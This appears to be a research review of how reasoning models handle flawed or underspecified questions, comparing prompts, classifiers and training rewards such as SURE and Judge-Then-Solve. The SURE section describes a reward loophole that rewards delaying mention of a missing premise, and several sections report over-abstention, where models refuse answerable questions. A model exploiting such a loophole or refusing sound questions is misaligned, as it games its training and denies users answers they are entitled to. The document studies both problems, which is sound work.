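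### Questions the model may have seen before

Many of the test questions are altered versions of public ones that may have been in the models' training data. A model that memorized the original could fill in the missing premise. In the original GSM8K problem about Kyle's book, the discount is 25% and the answer is $26. When the question left out the discount, R1 assumed 25% and answered $26.

This looks like memory, but R1 may also have chosen 25% because it is a common discount and gives a whole number of dollars. A 20% discount, which R1 also considered, would give $24.375. One example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

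Fan and colleagues could test this with the data they already have. Their judge recorded whether each answer matched the original problem's answer, even when a premise was missing. If models gave the original answers much more often than reasonable guessing would allow, memory would be part of the explanation. They don't report how often the answers matched.

Such memory lowers abstention, because the model seems to have all the information it needs to answer. Training on questthat resemble the flawed ones in the test could raise it. Kirichenko and colleagues note that Tülu's training data included examples from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model shouldn't simply fulfil. Several of AbstentionBench's datasets also came from CoCoNot, so part of the rise in Tülu's overall abstention rate during training could come from training on similar questions. This makes the fall in its abstention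 on underspecified questions more notable.

AbstentionBench is also entirely public, so later models may score higher because they were trained on its questions. Its makers suggest using private or newly generated questions to avoid this.

### When a silent repair is reasonable

A model that corrects a flawed question without comment isn't always making a mistake. If a user types that James runs "3 tmes a week", or calls James "she" once, the model doesn't need to mention the error. Only one correction is plausible in each case, and the answer is the same as if the user had written the question correctly.

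The repair becomes a failure when the model has to make a choice that affects the answer. A model that answers 540 to the contradictory version of James's question has treated one premise as wrong without stating this. The question about Kyle's book doesn't even have a short list of possible answers, because any discount gives a possible price.

Sometimes a model should mention a repair even when it is obvious. Suppose the dog owner from the first section writes that the prescription is for 5 grams per kilogram. The owner almost certainly means milligrams, since 5 grams would be a thousand times the stated dose. But the label might contain the error, and the owner would want to know. The model should say that it assumes milligrams and recommend checking with the vet, because a wrong dose could do far more harm than an extra sentence.

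The tests differ in how they score a response that openly repairs a flawed question before answering it. The AbstentionBench judge accepts a response that points out a mistaken assumption and then answers a corrected question, or one that answers each possible reading of an ambiguous question. Fan and colleagues' judge is given only the last two paragraphs of a response, so it could count a similar response as a plain answer. The dispute over BullshitBench is partly about how to score such responses.

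A test could measure overcorrection by including questions with obvious typos among the sound ones. A good model would answer the questions with typos and still flag any question that is missing a needed number.

### How well people do

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* includes an exploratory experiment with people. The researchers recruited 126 native English speakers online and analysed the responses of the 83 who passed every part of an attention check. The test had 12 grade-school mathematics problems and 12 common-sense questions, and half of each group were unanswerable.

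Each participant answered six of the questions. Before starting, participants read in the instructions that some questions had no definitive answer, and they saw an example of each kind. For each question, they first pressed a button marked "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable", then typed an answer or explained why there wasn't one. A reminder of what the two buttons meant stayed on the screen.

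Participants recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance would predict (the analysis gives a 96% probability that this is a real effect). They were more accurate on answerable questions, but this difference came mainly from the mathematics questions and was not clear on the common-sense ones.

The size of the difference in mathematics cannot be interpreted. The estimate is 16.7 in log-odds, which would make the odds of a correct judgement about 18 million times higher for answerable problems. Estimates this large usually arise when participants make almost no mistakes in one condition, because the data then set almost no upper limit on the estimate. Nearly everyone probably recognised the answerable problems as answerable, while some people missed the gaps in the others.

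The evidence about missing premises is also thin, because it rests on only six mathematics problems. The unanswerable common-sense questions had false premises, unclear intent or no known answer.

All seven reasoning models in the study abstained less reliably than people did. Taken together, their odds of abstaining correctly were about 2.8 times lower. The models were given a warning in the prompt, as the participants were, which makes the comparison fairer than it would be with ordinary prompts. But the models faced hundreds of unanswerable questions and had to object in their own words, while the participants could object by pressing a button and had 12 questions, which the researchers had selected for sounding natural.

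People and models also both did better on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Only three of the seven models probably had a larger gap than people did.

Participants who answered an unanswerable question often made an assumption to do so. For example, a person asked who the prime minister is might name the one in their own country. People naturally fill gaps this way in conversation, but the test counts it as an error. The reasoning models were more likely to estimate a missing number, such as how many students a campus usually has.

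### How long people take

Participants took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The estimated difference was 3%, though the data are compatible with one of up to about 20%. On the mathematics problems, they seem to have been slightly quicker when information was missing. Hard answerable problems took about 39% longer than unanswerable ones, which makes sense if people stop working once they find the gap.

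The researchers contrast this with models that write more when they should abstain. The contrast is strong for R1, whose responses became 2.6 times as long in the experiment by Fan and colleagues, but much weaker in the researchers' own data. Before training, their four models wrote about 20% more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, and the human data don't rule out an increase close to that size. Time is also only a rough measure of thinking because it includes reading and typing, but the times for pressing the button alone showed the same pattern.

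The results only partly support Fan and colleagues' remark that humans and even models without reasoning training are "often immune" to overthinking questions with missing premises. Fan and colleagues didn't test any people. The human study suggests that attentive adults who expect flawed questions don't spend much longer on them, but some still fail to recognise them. The study excluded a third of its participants for inattention and warned the rest about flawed questions, so it can't show how people respond to flawed questions they don't expect.

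### The age of the captain

Classroom research gives a better idea of how people respond without a warning. In 1980 the Institute for Research on Mathematics Teaching in Grenoble asked 97 French primary-school pupils how old a ship's captain is if there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on the ship. Seventy-six of them calculated an age from those numbers, for instance by adding them to get 36.

The Swiss psychologist Kurt Reusser described a similar case in *Problem Solving Beyond the Logic of Things* (1988). Pupils were told that a flock had 125 sheep and 5 dogs, and were asked for the shepherd's age. One pupil tried 125 + 5 = 130 and 125 − 5 = 120, rejected both as too old, and settled on 125 ÷ 5 = 25. The pupil checked whether the answer was a plausible age, but not whether the flock had anything to do with the shepherd's age. R1 similarly looked for a plausible discount on Kyle's book.

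French researchers explained the captain result by what Guy Brousseau called the didactic contract, the unwritten expectations between a teacher and a class. Pupils learn that a teacher's problem has an answer, that they should use the numbers given, and that their job is to find the right operation. A pupil who follows these rules will do well on almost every exercise at school. In their review *Making Sense of Word Problems* (2000), Lieven Verschaffel, Brian Greer and Erik De Corte likewise attribute such answers mainly to the kinds of problems pupils get and to classroom habits, and less to a lack of ability.

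This resembles the best-supported explanation for reasoning models, which is that nearly all their training questions have answers and training rewards an attempt. But the causes may differ, since a child may also answer to please the teacher or avoid looking foolish.

On questions of this kind, the models did far better than the pupils. Even QwQ, the weakest of the twelve models on the swapped questions in MiP-SVAMP, abstained on 56% of them, while at most 21 of the 97 pupils (22%) declined to calculate the captain's age. But the captain problem has been famous for decades, so the models' training data probably includes it and explanations of why it has no answer.

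## What gets a reasoning model to stop and name the flaw?

Telling a reasoning model to check the question before solving it makes it abstain far more often on flawed questions and does little harm on sound ones. Intervening while the model reasons, or retraining it, can raise abstention further. But the larger gains can come with over-abstention, where the model refuses questions that do have an answer. Several studies don't report over-abstention or understate it.

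### Asking for a check

The instruction to check the premises worked well on PCBench, but Li and colleagues gave it only with flawed problems. Two other studies tested prompts on both flawed and sound questions.

Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question, describing when a model should abstain. It raised abstention in both reasoning and instruction-tuned models without a significant loss of precision. They doubt that it fixes the underlying problem, which they see as an inability to reason about uncertainty. The precision result counts somewhat against that view, because a model that couldn't tell flawed questions from sound ones would have abstained more on both, and its precision would have fallen. However, the prompt describes the kinds of question in AbstentionBench, so it might help less with flaws it doesn't describe.

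Gu and colleagues tested a prompt that instructs the model to check first that it has all the necessary information, to say explicitly if something is missing or ambiguous, and otherwise to answer in as few tokens as possible. With this prompt, the abstention rate rose from 18.6% to 52.7% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and from 21.1% to 65.8% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. Their responses to flawed questions also became about two thirds shorter.

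For the first model, the prompt mainly increased how often it abstained after noticing the missing information. With the prompt, it detected the gap in 57% of the flawed questions, up from 45%, and abstained on 93% of those, up from 41%. Better detection alone would have raised its overall abstention rate only to 23% (0.565 × 0.411), compared with 42% (0.933 × 0.453) from more frequent abstention after detection alone.

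The two models refused only 0.4% and 1.2% of the sound questions. Their accuracy on the ones they answered fell by 2.7 and 3.5 percentage points, perhaps because the prompt also included an instruction to be brief. Keeping the check but removing that instruction might avoid most of the loss.

### Stepping in during the trace

Liu and colleagues built a method that intervenes only when a question looks unanswerable and doesn't change the model's weights. It uses the linear classifier described earlier, which takes the model's activations as input.

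Suppose the question about James leaves out the sprint length. The model writes that the total is nine times the length, then begins a new thought with "Wait, maybe each sprint is 100 metres." The method treats words such as "wait" as boundaries between segments of the trace. At each boundary, the classifier estimates the probability that the question is unanswerable. If the estimate is below a threshold, the model continues.

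If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the program inserts an instruction into the trace. The instruction forbids assumptions that the question doesn't state and warns that the question may lack information. The model must stop immediately and answer "I don't know" if any part of its reasoning depends on an undefined operation, a missing value or an unspecified condition. The method also ends the reasoning early so that the model doesn't start another round of guesses.

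The table compares this method with Dynasor-CoT and DEER, two early-stopping methods designed for sound questions. Dynasor-CoT repeatedly asks the model for an interim answer and stops when it gets the same one three times in a row. DEER stops once the model is confident enough in an interim answer. Each cell gives the abstention rate on unanswerable SUM problems, then the accuracy on answerable ones.

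| Model | No intervention | Dynasor-CoT | DEER | Classifier and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% / 62.0% | 35.9% / 55.3% | 24.3% / 60.9% | 60.9% / 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% / 69.7% | 56.3% / 62.7% | 28.9% / 63.7% | 73.9% / 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% / 70.4% | 51.2% / 66.2% | 39.8% / 63.8% | 74.3% / 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% / 60.9% | 65.6% / 60.3% | 63.4% / 63.8% | 75.3% / 61.6% |
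| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% / 66.6% | 66.2% / 63.4% | 63.9% / 68.2% | 78.2% / 65.0% |

The method raised abstention by 24 to 53 points on these competition problems and never lowered accuracy by more than 2.5 points. On the easier UMWP problems, it raised abstention by 7 to 30 points and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. Most of the new abstentions came with a correct reason. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on SUM, abstentions rose by 37 points, and abstentions with a correct reason rose by 29.

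Dynasor-CoT and DEER also increased abstention, but they produced more made-up answers too. Both stop the reasoning once the model settles on an answer, which may be a guess if the question is flawed. Liu and colleagues confirmed the problem by removing each half of their own method in turn.

| Model | Version | Abstained | Made up an answer | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | No intervention | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% |
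| | Early exit only | 26.1% | 33.4% | 40.5% |
| | Instruction only | 43.3% | 18.3% | 38.4% |
| | Both | 60.9% | 15.7% | 23.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | No intervention | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% |
| | Early exit only | 43.5% | 35.2% | 21.3% |
| | Instruction only | 49.7% | 16.2% | 34.2% |
| | Both | 73.9% | 14.8% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | No intervention | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% |
| | Early exit only | 59.2% | 30.3% | 10.6% |
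| | Instruction only | 73.6% | 13.7% | 12.7% |
| | Both | 75.3% | 12.4% | 12.3% |

Early exit alone rescued many unfinished traces, but about 30% to 53% of them, depending on the model, turned into made-up answers. This leaves users worse off, because made-up answers are harder to spot than unfinished ones. The instruction reduced both unfinished traces and made-up answers.

The classifier also helped. Liu and colleagues tried replacing it with a rule that inserted the instruction whenever the model's interim answer was "I don't know", and the three models in this table abstained 8 to 32 points less often. But they didn't test the obvious simpler alternative of putting the same strict instruction in the prompt for every question. Their original prompt was milder and didn't suggest that anything was wrong.

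The method needs access to the model's activations and thousands of labelled questions to train the classifier. A developer or a user of an open model can meet those conditions, but someone who uses a closed model through its API can't.

### Mixing unanswerable questions into training

Developers who already train a model with reinforcement learning can add unanswerable problems and reward the model for refusing to answer them. The next table shows the results for all four models that Shi and colleagues trained with the 10% mixture described earlier. The first figure in each cell is from ordinary training and the second is from training with the mixture.

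| Model | Refused, UMWP | Refused, SUM | Refused, SelfAware | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

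The published table gives Llama's loss on GSM8K as one point, but the accuracies in the same table differ by four points. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, stayed the same for the three Qwen models. The drops on AMC 2023 look larger, but that competition has only 40 problems, so a ten-point drop is four problems.

The three larger models' gain can't come from refusing at random. UMWP and GSM8K both consist of elementary word problems, and UMWP takes some of its problems from GSM8K. Yet Qwen2.5-7B refused 81% of the flawed problems and still solved 88% of the sound ones, so it must have been telling them apart.

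The smallest model's average refusal rate stayed at about 15% when unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training set, but rose to about 90% when they made up 30%. A 1% share was too little to make a difference for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

Raising the share to 50% pushed refusals to around 95% or more in several models, but it lowered average accuracy from 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. The reward helps to explain this. Suppose a model can't tell whether a problem is flawed, a share f of the training problems is unanswerable, and the model solves answerable problems with probability p. Refusing then earns f on average, while answering earns

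(1 − f) × p.

If p is 50%, answering is better when f is 10% (0.45 against 0.10), but refusing is better when f is 50% (0.50 against 0.25). Training with that much unanswerable material rewards a model for refusing whenever it is unsure, even if it has found no flaw. The high refusal rates when f is 50% are therefore less impressive than the slightly lower ones when f is 10%.

Shi and colleagues emphasise the results on SelfAware because its questions are factual, while the training problems were all mathematical. They conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. But all 1,032 SelfAware questions in the test were unanswerable, and all five tests of accuracy were mathematical. A model that had learned to refuse every question outside mathematics would also have scored close to 100% on SelfAware. Testing the same models on ordinary factual questions would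 show whether they had learned more than that.

### The SURE reward

A model that notices a missing premise and then writes another thousand tokens has two faults, and a reward for the right final response addresses only one. The reward in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, called SURE for "sufficiency-aware reasoning efficiency", also charges the model for what it writes after noticing. For each response,

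r = 0.5 + 0.5 × acc − 0.5 × (n − k) / n.

Here acc is 1 if the model answered or abstained correctly, and 0 otherwise. The trace has n sentences, and k is the position of the first one that mentions missing information. A language model reads the trace sentence by sentence to find k. If there is no such sentence, the last term is zero. The table shows the reward for several responses to a question with a missing premise.

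| Final response | First mention of the gap | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains | Sentence 5 of 20 | 0.625 |
| Abstains | Sentence 5 of 6 | 0.917 |
| Abstains | Sentence 19 of 20 | 0.975 |
| Makes up an answer | Sentence 5 of 20 | 0.125 |
| Makes up an answer | Never | 0.5 |

Stopping soon after naming the gap raises the reward from 0.625 to 0.917, as intended. But the model could earn even more by keeping its trace at 20 sentences and not mentioning the gap until the nineteenth. The researchers recognised this loophole and checked whether the models had learned to exploit it. In the three models with about 4 billion parameters, the first mention stayed at roughly the same point while the traces became shorter. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first mention came earlier.

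The last two rows of the table show another possible loophole, because a model that notices the gap and guesses anyway gets a lower reward than one that guesses without mentioning it. So if none of the sampled responses to a question abstains, GRPO reinforces the guesses that don't mention the gap. Abstention did rise in training, which suggests this wasn't the main effect. But it would be worth checking whether the remaining wrong answers expressed doubt less often, because that would make the failure harder to spot in the trace.

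The paper gives two figures for the average gain in abstention, 14.7% in its abstract and 0.175 in its results. The 0.175 may be the average for all three rewards in the experiment and the 14.7% the average for SURE alone, since the sentence with the 0.175 directly follows a statement about all three. The two figures can't be the same gain expressed once as a percentage and once in percentage points, because an abstention rate can't exceed 1, so a rise of 0.175 is a relative gain of at least 17.5%.

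The other results fit this reading, because SURE raised abstention less than the reward for correctness alone did, to 77% against 85% on the AbstentionBench questions used in the earlier comparison of rewards. SURE's advantage was shortening the traces by 44% while lowering accuracy on answerable questions by only about 3 points. The reward for correctness alone lowered accuracy by 2 points but hardly shortened the traces, and the one with a plain length penalty lowered accuracy by 9.

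SURE also left the models more able to think at length when asked than the length penalty did. When a prompt described the task as very important and asked for detailed reasoning, the smaller SURE models wrote 354 more tokens on unanswerable questions, compared with an increase of 103 for those trained with the length penalty. That flexibility could matter for flaws that take several lines of algebra to find.

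The results on grade-school mathematics are harder to interpret. Each cell in the next table gives the abstention rate on questions with a missing value, then the accuracy on complete questions. The "early" column shows SURE partway through training, when it had used about as much computing time as the full run with the length penalty.

| Model | Correctness only | With length penalty | SURE, early | SURE, final |
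|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 69.1% / 75.2% | 71.1% / 72.5% | 73.7% / 92.2% | 79.2% / 72.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 71.8% / 73.8% | 66.0% / 73.0% | 56.6% / 92.4% | 61.1% / 71.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.8% / 76.8% | 87.2% / 62.8% | 76.6% / 95.4% | 72.6% / 76.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 69.8% / 78.6% | 69.2% / 68.2% | 62.4% / 74.4% | 63.0% / 70.6% |

SURE produced the highest final abstention rate only for Phi-4-mini. Oddly, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 95% after 20 training steps to 76% after 200, while its abstention rate also fell. The paper doesn't explain this. If the accuracy drop is real, stopping training early would have given a better model, and accuracy on easy problems fell much more than the small average loss suggests.

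SURE also did better than Liu and colleagues' method in the rerun on Qwen3-4B-Thinking described earlier. With SURE, the model abstained on 83.4% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 79.2% for the other method, and wrongly abstained on 18.4% of the answerable ones, compared with a third. But a model that refuses almost one answerable question in five would still annoy most users.

### A verdict before the solution

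Gu and colleagues trained models to decide whether a question is answerable before they start solving it, a method they call Judge-Then-Solve. At the start of its trace, the model lists what the question gives and asks, checks for anything missing, and gives a one-word verdict. If the verdict is "unanswerable", the model must end its trace there and explain why.

In one example, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, eats two slices herself, and wants to know how many are left. The trained model notes that the total number of slices is missing and stops. The answer depends on that total, since a pizza with 12 slices would leave 3 and one with 24 would leave 8.

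The training began with 1,091 example responses that GPT-5.2 had written in this format. Reinforcement learning with GRPO followed, using a reward with several parts. A response earns 1 for following the format and 1 if its verdict matches what it then does. If it meets both conditions, it gains another 1 for a correct answer or a justified abstention, or loses 1 for refusing a sound question. A further adjustment of at most 0.1 depends on length. Leaving that aside, the totals are

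- 3 for a correct answer to a sound question or an abstention on a flawed one
- 2 for a wrong answer to a sound question or a made-up answer to a flawed one
- 1 for refusing a sound question

provided the verdict and the response agree. A model that declares a question unanswerable and then answers it gets at most 1, so the reward directly discourages noticing the flaw and guessing anyway.

The next table compares this result with those from the prompt described earlier and from two simpler kinds of training. The last column for each model gives the approximate share of all sound questions that it answered correctly, which is the published share of questions it answered multiplied by its published accuracy. The paper's description of its grading indicates that accuracy covers only the questions a model answered. One version of Qwen answered 76.8% of the sound questions and had an accuracy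 of 89.0%, which would be impossible if refusals counted as errors.

| Version | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B: abstained, flawed | Refused, sound | Correct, sound | Qwen3-30B: abstained, flawed | Refused, sound | Correct, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.6% | 0% | 91.8% | 21.1% | 0% | 97.5% |
| Prompt | 52.7% | 0.4% | 88.7% | 65.8% | 1.2% | 92.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 52.7% | 0.6% | 89.8% | 63.6% | 1.0% | 95.1% |
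| Examples and reinforcement learning, no verdict | 61.1% | 2.3% | 89.7% | 69.2% | 1.6% | 93.5% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 7.6% | 80.2% | 72.4% | 5.3% | 88.4% |

Judge-Then-Solve had the highest abstention rate for both models, but it reduced accuracy on sound questions more than the paper suggests. Gu and colleagues describe this loss as mild, and their published accuracies fall by only 5 and 4 points. Counting refusals as errors raises the losses to about 12 and 9 points.

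The training raised the share of gaps that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B detected from 57% with the prompt alone to 89%, but Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking detected 73% with or without it. Both models abstained on more than 99% of the questions where they had detected a gap, as expected, since the format requires them to stop after an "unanswerable" verdict. Qwen3's remaining failures are therefore almost all gaps it didn't detect.

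Training the Qwen model to imitate the examples, without reinforcement learning, made it refuse 23% of the sound questions. It had learned the format but was far too quick to call questions unanswerable. Reinforcement learning then corrected most of these unjustified refusals, probably because it penalised them.

Simple reinforcement learning on missing-premise questions doesn't seem to make models worse at harder mathematics. Gu and colleagues gave the original and retrained models 450 competition problems, with eight attempts at each. The retrained Qwen model solved two more problems than the original, and the retrained R1 distillation solved five more. But a problem counted as solved if any of the eight attempts succeeded, so occasional refusals wouldn't show up in these results.

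### Choosing a remedy

How much over-abstention is acceptable depends on how often users ask flawed questions. If a made-up answer and a lost correct answer are equally bad, the results for the two models in the last table show that Judge-Then-Solve beats the prompt for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B only when more than about 19% of questions are flawed. For the Qwen model, the threshold is about 40%. Few users ask that many flawed questions, so the prompt is the better choice for everyday use. In medicine, a made-up answer may be many times worse than a refusal, which could easily make Judge-Then-Solve the better choice.

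The prompt also lowers accuracy on sound questions. By the same calculation, it helps overall only if more than about 8% or 9% of questions are flawed. Simple reinforcement learning matched it on flawed questions and lost less accuracy on sound ones, so a developer who can retrain the model has a reason to do so.

The methods' effects also vary by model. The classifier and inserted instruction helped most where abstention was already low, and the gain on SUM was 53 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B but 24 for Qwen3-14B. Mixed training data failed in a model with 1.5 billion parameters unless the share of unanswerable problems was high. None of the retraining experiments used a model with more than about 30 billion parameters. The closest evidence for larger models comes from OpenAI, which trained gpt-5-thinking on requests with missing content. The model then improved much more on missing images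 than on AbstentionBench.

Most of these tests also used flaws much like those in training. The classifier and the mixed training data both relied on SUM, whose five kinds of flaw come from UMWP, the other main test. The SURE models were trained on one part of AbstentionBench and tested on another. Gu and colleagues trained mainly on mathematics and also tested on history and medical questions, which is harder, but their main results average all the subjects together.

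The largest gap in the research is on contradictory premises. None of the studies separately reports how well its remedy works on them, although SUM and UMWP include some impossible conditions. SURE and Judge-Then-Solve both check for missing information. But if James's sprints add up to 540 metres and the question also gives his total as 400, nothing is missing, so a model trained to check for missing information could reasonably classify the question as complete.
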